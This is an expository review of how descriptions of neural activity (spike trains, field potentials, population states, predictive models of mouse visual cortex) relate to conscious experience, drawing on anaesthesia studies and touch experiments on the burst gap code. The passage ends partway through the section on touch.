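# From Spike Trains to Conscious States: Which Descriptions of Neural Activity Connect the Levels

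## Spikes, brain dynamics and experience: what a link must show

The neuroscience of consciousness studies how brain activity relates to what a person experiences. Much of its evidence comes from the electrical signals of neurons, the cells that carry and process information in the nervous system. A neuron signals mainly by firing. When it fires, the voltage across its membrane rises and falls sharply, and this pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels along the cell's output fibre to other neurons. A neuron's spike train is the list of times at which it fired. Researchers can record spike trains to within a fraction of a millisecond, but relating them to the experience of seeing a face or dreaming is much harder, partly because researchers have not settled on a scale for describing the activity. The proposed scales range from the timing of single spikes to slow rhythms that span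 the whole cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

A descriptor is a quantity or structure that researchers compute from neural activity and propose as the counterpart of some feature of experience. A link is a claim that the two correspond, for example that a certain group of neurons fires faster whenever a person sees a face. Evidence can support or refute a link.

### What electrodes pick up

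A spike measures tens of millivolts inside the cell. Just outside, it shrinks to tens or hundreds of microvolts and lasts under two milliseconds, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*. A fine electrode in brain tissue can therefore pick out spikes from the few cells nearest its tip.

Larger signals come from the same tissue by addition. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, explain that every current crossing a cell membrane contributes to the voltage at every point around it. For a single source of current *I* in uniform tissue of conductivity σ, the voltage at distance *r* is

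V = I / (4πσr).

Current that enters a neuron at one place leaves it at another, and the two opposite contributions to the voltage partly cancel. The voltage from such a pair falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the signal. Spikes are so brief that those of neighbouring cells seldom coincide, but the currents at synapses, the contacts where one neuron acts on another, last longer, so they overlap and add up. Slow signals therefore mostly reflect the input that many neurons receive, and only indirectly the spikes they send out.

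The local field potential (LFP) is the slower part of the voltage at an electrode inside the brain, traditionally the part below about 100 cycles per second. Estimates of its reach have ranged from several hundred micrometres to a few millimetres. *Local origin of field potentials in visual cortex* (2009) reports that more than 95% of the signal in that area comes from within 250 micrometres of the electrode. Electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram (EEG), which tracks changes over milliseconds but blurs their location. Buzsáki and colleagues estimate that each scalp electrode averages over an area of 10 square centimetres or more. They add that the scalp signal usually bears little visible relation to the firing of the individual neurons beneath it. Different cellular events can also produce nearly the same wave, so the wave does not uniquely identify the events that produced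 it.

### Population states and information

The activity of three neurons in a ten-millisecond window can be written as three digits, with 1 for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that stays silent. The pattern 101 means that the first and third neurons fired and the second did not. It is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and this point is the population state. If firing rates replace the ones and zeros, the point's position along each axis can vary continuously, and the point traces a path as the activity changes. A space with five hundred axes, for five hundred neurons, can't be drawn, but distances and directions work the same way in it.

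Coarse-graining maps many detailed states onto fewer large-scale ones. For example, counting how many of three neurons are active reduces the eight possible patterns to four values, so 110, 101 and 011 all become "two". The count is a macroscopic variable. The coarse-grainings used in research differ from this one mainly in size. *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* pools the spikes of simulated neurons into 100 groups of 49 neighbours to approximate what surface and scalp electrodes record.

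Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a state before looking. For states with probabilities *p*, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

in bits. If the eight patterns are equally likely, H is 3 bits, one yes-or-no question per neuron. The count takes the values zero, one, two and three with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which gives about 1.81 bits. The rule has thrown away 1.19 bits of detail.

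Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(R; S) = H(R) − H(R | S),

where the last term is the uncertainty about R that remains once S is known. Suppose a person sees a face on half the trials and a house on the rest, and a neuron fires on three-quarters of the face trials and one-quarter of the house trials. Overall it fires half the time, an entropy of 1 bit. Once the percept is known, 0.81 bits remain, so neuron and percept share 0.19 bits. A neuron that fired for every face and no house would share the full bit. The quantity is symmetrical and says nothing about causes, and a neuron can carry information that the rest of the brain never uses.

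A coarse-grained variable cannot hold more information about a percept than the detailed state it is computed from, and it may hold far less. Suppose one neuron fires only for faces and another only for houses. Which neuron is active identifies the percept, but the number of active neurons is always one, so it carries no information about the percept.

### Conscious state, conscious content and responsiveness

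Many researchers say they are looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest set of neural events sufficient for a given experience. Singer (2015), in *State or content of consciousness?*, objects that the phrase covers two targets. One is the conscious state, meaning whether and how fully someone is conscious, as in waking, dreaming or deep sleep. The other is conscious content, meaning what the person experiences at a given moment, such as a colour or a vibration. Someone whose brain is in a state that permits experience can still fail to see a particular picture, so a descriptor that distinguishes waking from coma may not show whether the person sees a face or a house.

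Responsiveness, the ability to react to commands or stimuli, is also distinct from consciousness. The clearest cases are surgical patients who have been paralysed by a muscle relaxant but are still conscious despite the anaesthetic. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* uses them to illustrate a framework by Sanders and colleagues, which also distinguishes consciousness from connectedness, or awareness of the surroundings. A dreamer, for example, is conscious but disconnected. Anaesthetists can use the isolated forearm test to look for connected patients. An inflated cuff keeps the relaxant out of one arm so that the patient can squeeze a hand on command.

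A comparison of two anaesthetics shows why the distinction matters for measurement. In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015) gave propofol to six healthy volunteers and ketamine to another six, in doses that left them unrousable. The two groups would have looked equally unconscious to an onlooker. Afterwards, nobody in the propofol group reported any experience, but all six who had received ketamine reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to the room. *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* reprints a shortened version of one account, in which the volunteer fell backwards into space and then discussed an abstract problem with acquaintances aboard a futuristic vessel.

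Other studies show a less clean contrast than six against none. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies and found that 44% to 100% of participants in ketamine experiments recalled dreams, compared with 0% to 77% in propofol experiments. In large surgical trials, where patients received mixed drugs and were often interviewed later, the usual figure is 3% to 8%. Recall seems to depend heavily on when people are asked. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures to capture*, woke 20 volunteers up to three times each from deep propofol sedation while the infusion kept running. Of 52 awakenings, 24 produced reports of experience, 5 produced reports of none, and 23 yielded nothing usable. Shouting and a hard pinch could rouse these volunteers, so their sedation was lighter than in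 the 2015 experiment, which may explain part of the difference. Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, also used forced awakenings and concluded that unresponsiveness "rarely denoted unconsciousness". People who have had propofol do often report nothing once they have recovered, but this is weak evidence that they experienced nothing.

### How experience becomes data

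Nobody can record an experience directly, so researchers most often rely on an immediate report, given in words or by pressing a button. Turning these reports into data takes more judgement than a table of results shows. Bajwa and colleagues first asked "What did you experience?" and then "Did you experience anything?". They graded the answers to the open question from vivid scenes through vague impressions to "white" reports, in which people remember having experienced something but not what. They then used both answers to sort the reports into three classes: experience, no experience and no information. To check whether the volunteers invented answers, they asked them which countries certain cities were in, including some cities that don't exist. The volunteers rarely invented an answer.

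Behaviour can sometimes reveal a percept without any report. For example, when each eye receives a different moving pattern, reflexive eye movements tend to follow the pattern that the person currently sees. Measuring these movements makes a report unnecessary, but it assumes that the reflex follows experience. Inferring experience from behaviour is harder still in trained animals. Singer argues that a monkey's lever press cannot establish that the monkey had a conscious percept, because people in mid-conversation stop at red lights without remembering that they saw them. This strict standard matters because much of the best single-neuron evidence comes from monkeys.

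Judging similarity requires less of a person than describing an experience. The person rates how alike two colours look, for many pairs, and colours rated as more alike are placed closer together. The ratings capture how experiences relate to one another, but not what any single experience is like.

When someone was unresponsive, researchers can often learn what they experienced only by asking them later. Sarasso and colleagues warn that people may forget dreams or unwittingly make them up on waking. Recall also doesn't establish when a dream occurred. Sikka and colleagues point out that it may have been in the last moments before waking rather than under full anaesthesia.

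### Three questions, and what "larger scale" means

Linking spike trains to experience raises three separate questions: whether a mathematical model can describe spike trains and predict new ones, whether anyone can predict features of experience from those spike trains, and whether that prediction needs descriptors at a larger scale, such as population states, rhythms or averages. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A touch nerve in the arm keeps firing when the skin vibrates even if the person is under anaesthesia, so we could not tell from a perfect model of that nerve whether the person feels the vibration.

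There are good reasons to use a larger-scale descriptor of brain activity even if the neurons completely determine its value. Suppose an EEG rhythm predicts whether people will report a dream, and the spikes of 200 recorded neurons do not. This would not show that the rhythm contains something neurons lack, because the rhythm sums currents from a vast number of cells that the electrodes in the tissue missed. Even with every neuron recorded, a researcher with a hundred trials could not reliably fit a rule with millions of terms, while a rule based on an average needs only a few. The average is also easier to compare across people, since a neuron in one brain has no exact counterpart in another.

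Simulations show how large-scale signals depend on the currents of individual neurons. *A Biophysically Detailed Model of Neocortical Local Field Potentials* computes the LFP from the currents of more than 12,000 model neurons, and *BlueRecording* does the same for EEG and LFP with 4.2 million. Both add up membrane currents, with no separate term for the large-scale signal. It remains open whether a macroscopic variable has predictive or causal power that its individual parts lack, a question that formal measures of emergence address. Some philosophers also argue that no physical description at any scale explains why experience exists, and a successful prediction would not answer that argument.

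### Four checks for a link

A correlation between a descriptor of neural activity and an experience is easy to find, because so much else changes along with experience. Four checks separate stronger links from weaker ones.

A descriptor passes the constant-stimulus check if it changes when experience changes and the stimulus does not. If one eye is shown a face and the other a house, most people see them alternate every few seconds, although the images stay the same. A neuron that fires for as long as the face is on the retina is following the image, so a neuron that stops firing whenever the person sees the house is a better candidate for what the person sees.

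A descriptor should also be specific, meaning that it holds steady when only the stimulus, the report or responsiveness changes. Pressing a button, for example, involves neural activity for deciding and moving, and Singer considers separating awareness from its preconditions and consequences one of the hardest problems in the field. In anaesthesia, a descriptor that fell equally under ketamine and propofol would be tracking unresponsiveness. One that fell only under propofol would look better, but the 2015 experiment cannot show whether it tracks experience. As Sikka and colleagues observe, everyone who dreamed had received ketamine, so the effect of the drug is hard to separate from the effect of dreaming. Varying experience under a single drug avoids this problem. Bajwa and colleagues tried this with propofol, using measures of complexity, meaning how hard a pattern of activity is to compress.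 Complexity did not distinguish awakenings with experience from those without, but this is weak evidence because only five awakenings were without experience. Complexity also fell from waking to sedation even though most of the usable awakenings yielded reports of experience, which is a problem for anyone who interprets low complexity as unconsciousness.

Altering the descriptor should also alter the experience. This intervention check guards against choosing a descriptor that is only a by-product. Buzsáki and colleagues ask whether the brain's electric fields have any effect or are only a useful sign, as the heartbeat is to a doctor. They cite experiments in which weak currents applied from outside the skull detectably changed neural activity. The check is harder to apply to a macroscopic variable, because nobody can change one without also changing neurons. The three-neuron example suggests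 a way to handle this. Switching the pattern from 110 to 011 changes which neurons fire but leaves the count at two, while switching it from 110 to 100 changes the count. If experience stayed the same after the first switch but changed after the second, the count would be the better descriptor, though real brains rarely allow such a clean comparison.

Finally, a rule must generalise, predicting correctly in new people and new conditions. A rule fitted to one group may have picked up the quirks of those people or of the drug they received. Sikka and colleagues describe how Casey's group looked for EEG markers under dexmedetomidine, a sedative that acts differently from propofol, and then tested them under propofol and in natural sleep. Some markers carried over. The spectral exponent, which describes how steeply EEG power declines towards higher frequencies, separated unconsciousness from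 dreaming under both drugs. Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is based on counting distinct patterns in the signal, did so under propofol but not under dexmedetomidine.

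## Modelling and predicting spike trains

The easiest of the three questions to test is whether a mathematical model can describe and predict spike trains, because researchers can fit a model to one stretch of a recording and compare its predictions with another stretch. The models treat a spike train as a point process, a random process that produces events at particular moments. Statisticians use the same mathematics to model earthquakes and machine failures.

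### The chance of a spike in the next instant

A point process is fully described by its conditional intensity, which is the chance of a spike in the next instant, given everything that has happened so far, divided by the length of that instant. If N(t) counts the spikes up to time *t* and Hₜ stands for the history up to then,

λ(t | Hₜ) = lim P[N(t + Δ) − N(t) = 1 | Hₜ] / Δ, as Δ → 0.

An intensity of 10 spikes per second therefore means a chance of about 1% that the neuron fires in the next millisecond.

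A model that gives λ at every moment also gives the probability density of a whole spike train. For spikes at times u₁ to uₙ in a recording of length T, it is

λ(u₁) × … × λ(uₙ) × exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt).

The first part is large if the intensity was high whenever the neuron fired. The exponential penalises a model that keeps the intensity high all the time. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters that make the recorded train most probable.

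In the simplest model, the Poisson model, the intensity does not depend on earlier spikes. If the intensity is a constant λ, the share of intervals between spikes that are shorter than *x* is 1 − exp(−λx). For a neuron firing at 10 spikes per second, 1.98% of intervals would be shorter than 2 milliseconds. A real neuron has almost none this short, because it briefly cannot fire again after a spike. Letting the intensity vary with the stimulus does not remove the error, because a spike still does not lower the chance of another just after it.

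If a history term sets the intensity to zero for 2 milliseconds after each spike and then returns it to baseline, the model produces no intervals below 2 milliseconds. The baseline intensity has to rise slightly, to 10.2 spikes per second, to keep the average rate at 10.

### Stimulus, history and coupling

The generalised linear model (GLM) combines this history term with the effects of the stimulus and of other neurons. For neuron *i*,

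log λᵢ(t) = bᵢ + kᵢ·x(t) + Σₛ hᵢ(s) yᵢ(t − s) + Σⱼ Σₛ cᵢⱼ(s) yⱼ(t − s).

Here x(t) is the recent stimulus, and y counts the spikes in each short time bin. The weights kᵢ describe which stimuli excite the neuron, the weights hᵢ describe how its own past spikes affect it, and the weights cᵢⱼ describe how the past spikes of neuron *j* affect it. The constant bᵢ sets the baseline. The terms add up to the logarithm of the intensity, so each one multiplies the intensity by some factor. A history weight of −5 just after a spike multiplies the intensity by about 0.007, which cuts the share of intervals below 2 milliseconds from one in 50 to about one in 7,000.

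Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2008), in *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population*, fitted this model to 27 cells in an isolated patch of macaque retina. They recorded every cell of two types in the patch while showing it a flickering pattern of random light and dark squares. Seven minutes of recording were enough to fit the model. When they showed a new stimulus many times, the model captured 80–95% of the variance in the average response of 26 of the cells.

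A version without coupling predicted these averages equally well. The coupling terms improved predictions of single trials, adding about 8% more information per spike. On nearly every trial, the coupled model's prediction matched the recorded spikes better than the cell's own average response did. Neighbouring cells share some of their random variation, so the spikes of one help to predict those of another. Pillow and colleagues point out that shared input could produce the same pattern, so coupling in the model need not mean a connection in the tissue. In paired recordings, neighbouring cells of one of the two types received strongly correlated input but showed no direct coupling.

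### Testing the fit by rescaling time

A model gives a smoothly varying intensity while the data are a list of moments, so subtracting one from the other does not measure the error. Brown, Barbieri and colleagues (2001), in *The Time-Rescaling Theorem and Its Application to Neural Spike Train Data Analysis*, describe a way around this. Imagine a clock that runs fast when the model's intensity is high and slowly when it is low. Between one spike and the next, it advances by

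τₖ = ∫ λ(t | Hₜ) dt, from uₖ₋₁ to uₖ.

If the model is correct, the spikes form a Poisson process with an intensity of 1 on this clock, however irregular they were in ordinary time. The values zₖ = 1 − exp(−τₖ) should then be spread evenly between 0 and 1. To test this, researchers sort the *n* values and plot them against the values expected from an even spread. The points should lie close to a diagonal line, with all of them within 1.36/√*n* of it in 95% of cases.

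For a constant intensity of 10 spikes per second, an interval of 2 milliseconds gives a *z* of about 0.02. A neuron that produces no shorter intervals leaves a gap at the bottom of the plot. If this were the model's only fault, it would take about 4,600 spikes, or nearly eight minutes of recording, for the gap to exceed the 95% limit. At higher firing rates, the gap exceeds the limit much sooner. Brown and colleagues tested models of a neuron in a monkey's frontal cortex using 486 spikes from 15 trials of 400 milliseconds each. At that average rate of about 81 spikes per second, a constant Poisson model would put 15% of intervals below 2 milliseconds. Their Poisson model with a time-varying rate went outside the limits for the shortest intervals. A model that also used the time since the last spike stayed within them and lay almost exactly on the diagonal.

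A model can pass this test and still leave out something that drives the neuron. Suppose a lamp flashes at random, ten times a second on average, and a neuron fires once after each flash. The spikes then form a Poisson process, so a model with a constant intensity of 10 spikes per second passes even though it omits the lamp. A model with a stimulus term would predict the spikes far better.

### A distance between two spike trains

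Another way to study timing is to measure how different two trains are. In *Metric-space analysis of spike trains*, Victor and Purpura define the distance between two trains as the smallest total for the changes that turn one into the other. Adding or deleting a spike adds 1 to the total, and moving a spike by Δt milliseconds adds q|Δt|, where q is a chosen constant. For example, suppose one train has spikes at 10 and 50 milliseconds and another has spikes at 14 and 90. Moving the first spike adds 4q. Moving the second adds 40q, while deleting it and adding a new one at 90 milliseconds adds 2.

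If *q* is 0.1 per millisecond, moving the first spike from 10 to 14 milliseconds adds 0.4 to the distance. Moving the second from 50 to 90 would add 4, but deleting it and inserting a new one adds only 2, so the total distance is 2.4. Deleting and reinserting a spike adds less than moving it whenever the gap exceeds 2/*q*, here 20 milliseconds.

The choice of *q* determines how much timing matters. At *q* = 0, moving a spike adds nothing to the distance, so the distance between the two trains is zero because each contains two spikes. At a very large *q*, even a tiny shift adds more than replacing the spike would, so the distance is 4. Experimenters can vary *q* to find the value at which responses to the same stimulus cluster most tightly. If they cluster more tightly at a value above zero than at zero, the timing of the spikes carries information about the stimulus that their number does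 not.

### Predicting the visual cortex of a mouse

A weighted sum of recent light levels predicts much of the activity of neurons in the retina. Cortical neurons respond to more complicated features, and researchers now use large neural networks to learn them. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. They trained the shared core of their network on eight of the mice, using about 66,000 neurons and more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video. Researchers train a foundation model on a large, varied dataset and then adapt it to new cases.

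The network first computes which part of the video reaches the retina from the position of the mouse's eye. The core then turns the video into 512 features at each location, taking the mouse's running speed and pupil size into account. Finally, a readout predicts each neuron's activity as the exponential of a weighted sum of these features. This last step has the same form as a GLM, with learned features in place of the raw stimulus. It has no terms for the past activity of the neuron or its neighbours.

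The recordings came from calcium imaging. The mice's neurons carried a protein that glows when calcium enters a firing cell, and a microscope scanned each neuron between 6.3 and 6.9 times a second. Software then estimated the spiking activity from the glow. One sample about every 150 milliseconds is too slow to show whether two spikes came 2 milliseconds apart, so we can't conclude anything about fine timing from the model's success.

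Even a perfect model of the stimulus could not match these responses exactly, because a neuron responds differently each time the same video plays. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the correlation between the predicted and recorded average responses by an estimate of the highest correlation possible:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max,

CC_max = √{[N Var(ȳ) − mean Var(y)] / [(N − 1) Var(ȳ)]}.

N is the number of repeats, *y* is the response to a single showing, and ȳ is the average over repeats. Suppose a fifth of the variance in single responses repeats from one showing to the next and the rest is noise. Averaging ten showings reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.08, so the average has a variance of 0.28, of which 0.2 is repeatable. The highest correlation a model could reach with this average is √(0.2/0.28), or about 0.85. A model that reaches 0.6 gets a normalised score of 0.71, but it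 would account for only about 10% of the variance in single responses.

To test the core on new mice, Wang and colleagues froze it and fitted only the remaining parts of the network to each animal. With less than 30 minutes of video per mouse, the median score on new natural videos passed 0.65 in all four mice. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to do the same. A score of 0.65 means the model captures roughly 42% of the repeatable variance in a typical neuron.

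The model also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli it wasn't trained on, including still images, moving dots and noise patterns. For drifting striped patches, recordings from a new mouse watching 16 minutes of natural video were enough for a median above 0.55. The model also reproduced the preferences of individual neurons. Among the 11% of neurons most strongly tuned to orientation, the preferred angle in the model typically differed from the measured one by 4 degrees. These results are better evidence than a good fit to more video, because a network could have predicted responses to natural scenes from regularities that abstract patterns lack.

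More data would probably raise these scores further. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained a successor on calcium imaging from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. Its accuracy kept improving with more data, but making the network larger soon stopped helping much. Results in monkeys vary more by area. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), the correlation between predicted and average responses exceeded 0.4 for 84% of neurons in the primary visual cortex, but for only 52% in V4, an area further along the visual pathway.

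### Models trained on recorded spikes

Models of this kind also exist for spikes recorded with electrodes, which keep the timing that calcium imaging loses. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) explains that the Neural Data Transformer estimates firing rates from binned spikes, while POYO treats each spike as a separate input. Training such models across animals is difficult because every recording contains different neurons. Willeke and colleagues describe NEDS, a 2025 model trained on about 30,000 neurons from 74 sessions. They also cite 2025 work on monkey and human motor cortex in which differences between recordings limited the gains from more data.

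*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models on one dataset of spikes from 276 brain regions in 139 mice, recorded while the animals turned a wheel to move a striped patch to the centre of a screen. The researchers trained the models on recordings from 126 mice, then adjusted them to recordings from the other 13. In one task, the models forecast the last 200 milliseconds of activity in each window. In another, they estimated the activity of hidden neurons from that of the others. Accuracy is the fraction of deviance explained, which is 0 for a prediction no better than each neuron's average rate and 1 for a perfect match.

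| Task | Best model trained across mice | Best model trained on one session |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | NDT-Stitch, 0.177 | NDT, 0.158 |
| Hidden neurons | MtM, 0.191 | LFADS, 0.176 |

Training on other mice helped, but no model was best at everything. POYO+, a later version of POYO, was best overall at decoding behaviour but did poorly at identifying which brain region a neuron came from. The results also depended on testing within interleaved five-minute blocks. When Andre and colleagues instead fitted the models to the start of a session and tested them on the end, prediction became so hard that the models were barely distinguishable.

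These fractions look low partly because single spikes are unpredictable. If a Poisson neuron's rate switches between 5 and 15 spikes per second and its spikes are counted in 20-millisecond bins, even a model that gives the exact rate at every moment explains only about 7% of the deviance. Without an estimate of the highest achievable score, we can't tell whether a score of 0.18 comes from a mediocre model or from one close to the best possible.

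*SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score depends on what it has to predict. The models forecast spike counts 50 milliseconds ahead for about 89,800 neurons and were tested on later parts of the sessions they were trained on. The correlation between predictions and data was 0.76 for the summed activity of all neurons in a session, but averaged only 0.08 to 0.18 for single neurons, depending on the brain region. In one session, the estimated ceiling on the single-neuron correlation was only 0.17.

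Averaging alone can produce a gap this large. If 700 neurons share 2% of their variance and otherwise vary independently, the shared part makes up 93% of the variance of their average. A large-scale variable can therefore be much easier to predict than its parts.

Neurons that fire more regularly than a Poisson process were the hardest to predict, with an average correlation of 0.07 against 0.15 for the rest. Their counts hardly vary from bin to bin, so small timing errors greatly reduce the correlation, and 50-millisecond bins hide the rhythm that a history term could use. Minnick and colleagues also fitted a GLM that used the recent activity of every neuron in a session. It matched the training data perfectly, but its predictions had a correlation of −0.015 with new data. Coupling terms worked for 27 retinal cells, but hundreds of neurons require far too many of them to fit without some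 constraint.

### Reconstructing the dynamics

One way to restrain them is to assume that a few hidden variables drive the whole population. The model then consists of a rule for how the hidden state *z* changes and a rule for how it sets each neuron's intensity:

zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, inputₜ), λᵢ(t) = exp(aᵢ·zₜ + bᵢ).

The model no longer needs separate coupling terms between neurons, because the shared state links them. Researchers can use a recurrent neural network for F and train it on recorded activity. LFADS, the best single-session model for hidden neurons in the comparison above, takes a similar approach.

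If the reconstruction is good, the network can run on its own and show the same long-term behaviour as the tissue, such as settling into a steady state or a rhythm. Accurate next-step prediction doesn't guarantee this, because small errors can build up until the simulated activity reaches states that the real activity never does. *The geometry of cognition* accordingly argues that models should reproduce behaviour and also the geometry and timescales of population activity. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) adds that most pretrained models were built for decoding or diagnosis, and that future ones need to include the brain's dynamics.

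The model predicts exactly the same spikes if the space of *z* is rotated and F and the weights *a* are adjusted to match, so there is no special reason to treat any single axis of the hidden state as a descriptor of experience. Properties that stay the same under this change, such as whether the activity returns to a steady state, are better candidates.

### What accurate prediction leaves open

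Models that predict neural activity equally well can differ in their internal representations. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks on the same recordings from mouse visual cortex. Two of them had almost the same accuracy, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. A simple classifier trying to identify the orientation of a striped pattern from their internal activity was right 78% of the time for the first and 61% for the second. Across all eight networks, better prediction tended to go with better readout, so predictive accuracy is useful but inconclusive evidence of what a network represents.

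A more serious problem for anyone interested in experience is that the noise ceiling counts everything that varies between repeats of a stimulus as noise, including any variation in what the animal sees. Suppose a mouse watches the same video many times and notices a faint pattern in it on half the showings. A neuron that fires only when the mouse notices the pattern will have an average response of half its full strength. A model that predicts this average can get a perfect normalised score without distinguishing the showings on which the mouse noticed the pattern from the others. Wang and colleagues' mice watched passively and gave no reports, so the recordings cannot separate the two cases. Pupil size and running may reflect some of the difference, but the model cannot separate a change in perception from a change in alertness.

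Models that use the activity of other neurons can track variation from trial to trial, but they still need something to connect that variation to perception. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale*, trained a network only to forecast spike counts and then applied a simple decoder to its forecasts. The decoder identified the mouse's choice on 75.7% of trials and the side of the stimulus on 66.1%, both at least about twice chance. Neither result measures what the mouse saw. In the wheel task that Andre and colleagues used, for example, some patches are faint and the patch is sometimes more likely to appear on one side, so a mouse can choose correctly without seeing it. Decoding a percept requires an experiment that holds the stimulus constant, such as binocular rivalry.

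## Touch: spike timing and the felt frequency of a vibration

A decoder is used to estimate what a person perceives from recorded spikes. In touch, researchers can also work in the other direction, by choosing a spike train, producing it in the nerves of someone's finger and asking what it feels like. They have studied the felt frequency of a vibration most closely this way. Below about 60 cycles per second (60 Hz), a vibration on the skin feels like flutter, and above that it feels more like a hum.

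### Recording from a single touch fibre and stimulating it

About 17,000 touch fibres serve the human hand. Fast-adapting fibres fire only while pressure on the skin is changing, and slowly adapting fibres keep firing under steady pressure. The fast-adapting fibres end either in Meissner corpuscles, which respond best to flutter, or in Pacinian corpuscles, which lie deeper and respond best to rapid vibration.

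Researchers can record from one of these fibres in an awake person by pushing a fine needle electrode through the skin into the nerve. Watkins, Durao de Carvalho Amante and colleagues (2022), in *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans*, did this at the wrist. They first found the patch of skin where touch made the fibre fire, then sent pulses of less than 10 microamperes through the same electrode. If the person feels the pulses in that patch, the current is probably exciting only that fibre. This works in about half of attempts.

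Stimulating a single fibre often produces a clear sensation. A Meissner fibre usually gives a small spot of vibration or tingling, and a Pacinian fibre gives vibration over a larger area. One type of slowly adapting fibre gives a spot of pressure. Watkins and colleagues describe 18 fibres of the other type that each produced a gentle, diffuse pressure, although earlier studies had found no consistent sensation for that type. The type of fibre stimulated therefore affects what kind of touch a person feels. Experimenters need to control the timing of the spikes to find out what it contributes.

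### One tap, one spike

An ordinary vibration gives poor control over a fibre's spikes, because their number depends on the vibration's strength as well as its frequency. If a probe vibrates weakly against the skin at 30 Hz, a fibre fires on only some of the cycles. A stronger vibration makes it fire once per cycle, or 30 times a second, and a still stronger one makes it fire twice per cycle, or 60 times a second. The felt frequency does not double with the firing rate. Vickery, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Tapping Into the Language of Touch*, conclude that a fibre's spike count could signal a vibration's strength but not its frequency.

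Birznieks and Vickery's laboratory replaced the smooth vibration with taps lasting about 2 milliseconds. A fibre needs nearly that long to recover from a spike, so each tap makes it fire at most once. Recordings from single fibres in awake people confirmed that the spikes matched the taps one for one. In *Spike timing matters in novel neuronal code involved in vibrotactile frequency perception*, Birznieks and Vickery (2017) grouped the taps into bursts and found that the felt frequency depended on the silent gap between bursts. They called this the burst gap code.

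A tap also sends a wave through the skin, which may excite distant fibres unreliably. To rule out an effect of the skin, Ng, Olausson and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal patterns in electrical nerve stimulation*, stimulated the nerve of the index finger with 0.1-millisecond electrical pulses instead of taps. In two people they also recorded the nerve's response at the wrist. Later pulses in a burst produced as large a response as the first, so the nerve reproduced the pattern faithfully.

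### Three codes and their predictions

All the patterns in the main experiment repeated every 43.5 milliseconds. For a burst of *n* pulses spaced *d* milliseconds apart, the silent gap is

gap = 43.5 − (n − 1)d.

The brain might judge frequency from the average number of pulses per second, the number of bursts per second, or the silent gap between bursts. If a burst of three pulses spaced 8.7 milliseconds apart repeats every 43.5 milliseconds, the mean rate is 69 pulses per second and the burst rate is 23 Hz. Each burst lasts 17.4 milliseconds, which leaves a gap of 26.1 milliseconds. The gap code therefore predicts a felt frequency of 38.3 Hz, the frequency of a regular train with 26.1 milliseconds between pulses.

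| Pulses per burst | Spacing (ms) | Gap (ms) | Mean rate predicts (Hz) | Burst rate predicts (Hz) | Gap predicts (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 39.15 | 46 | 23 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 4.35 | 34.8 | 69 | 23 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 4.35 | 30.45 | 92 | 23 | 32.8 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 26.1 | 69 | 23 | 38.3 |

The two patterns with three pulses have the same mean rate and burst rate, so only the gap code predicts that they will feel different.

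Twelve people took part. On each trial they felt one second of a burst pattern and one second of a regular train of pulses, in random order, and pressed a button to say which had the higher frequency. Each pattern was paired with each regular train 20 times. A pattern's felt frequency is the rate of the regular train that people judged higher than the pattern on half the trials.

The felt frequencies were a quarter to a half of what the mean rate predicts. They also rose as the gap shortened, although the burst rate stayed the same. A line with a slope of 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.4) related the felt frequencies to the reciprocal of the gap and accounted for 76% of the variance. The gap code predicts a slope of 1, and the burst rate predicts a slope of 0. Taps had given almost the same slope, 1.3. Electrical pulses felt slightly slower than taps, but the difference was smaller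 than the 20–30% that people typically need to tell two frequencies apart.

These results do well on the intervention check, because the experimenters changed the spike train directly and the felt frequency changed with it. They also rule out the simple explanation that the brain merges each burst into a single event, because events 43.5 milliseconds apart would then feel like 23 Hz whatever the gap between bursts. Some part of the nervous system must be sensitive to the time between the last pulse of one burst and the first pulse of the next.

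### How close two pulses must be

The gap code needs a rule for which pulses belong to the same burst. In a second experiment, Ng and colleagues gave eight people pairs of pulses separated by a fixed silence of 87 milliseconds, which corresponds to 11.5 Hz. They varied the interval within each pair from 4.35 to 56.55 milliseconds.

Intervals of up to about 13 milliseconds within the pair had no detectable effect on the felt frequency. Between 13 and 35 milliseconds, the felt frequency rose by about 0.2 Hz per millisecond, which would take it from 11.5 Hz to nearly 16 Hz. The mean rate at 35 milliseconds is 2/0.1218, or 16.4 pulses per second, so at that interval people were judging the pair roughly as two separate events. Beyond 35 milliseconds, the felt frequency fell slowly along with the mean rate.

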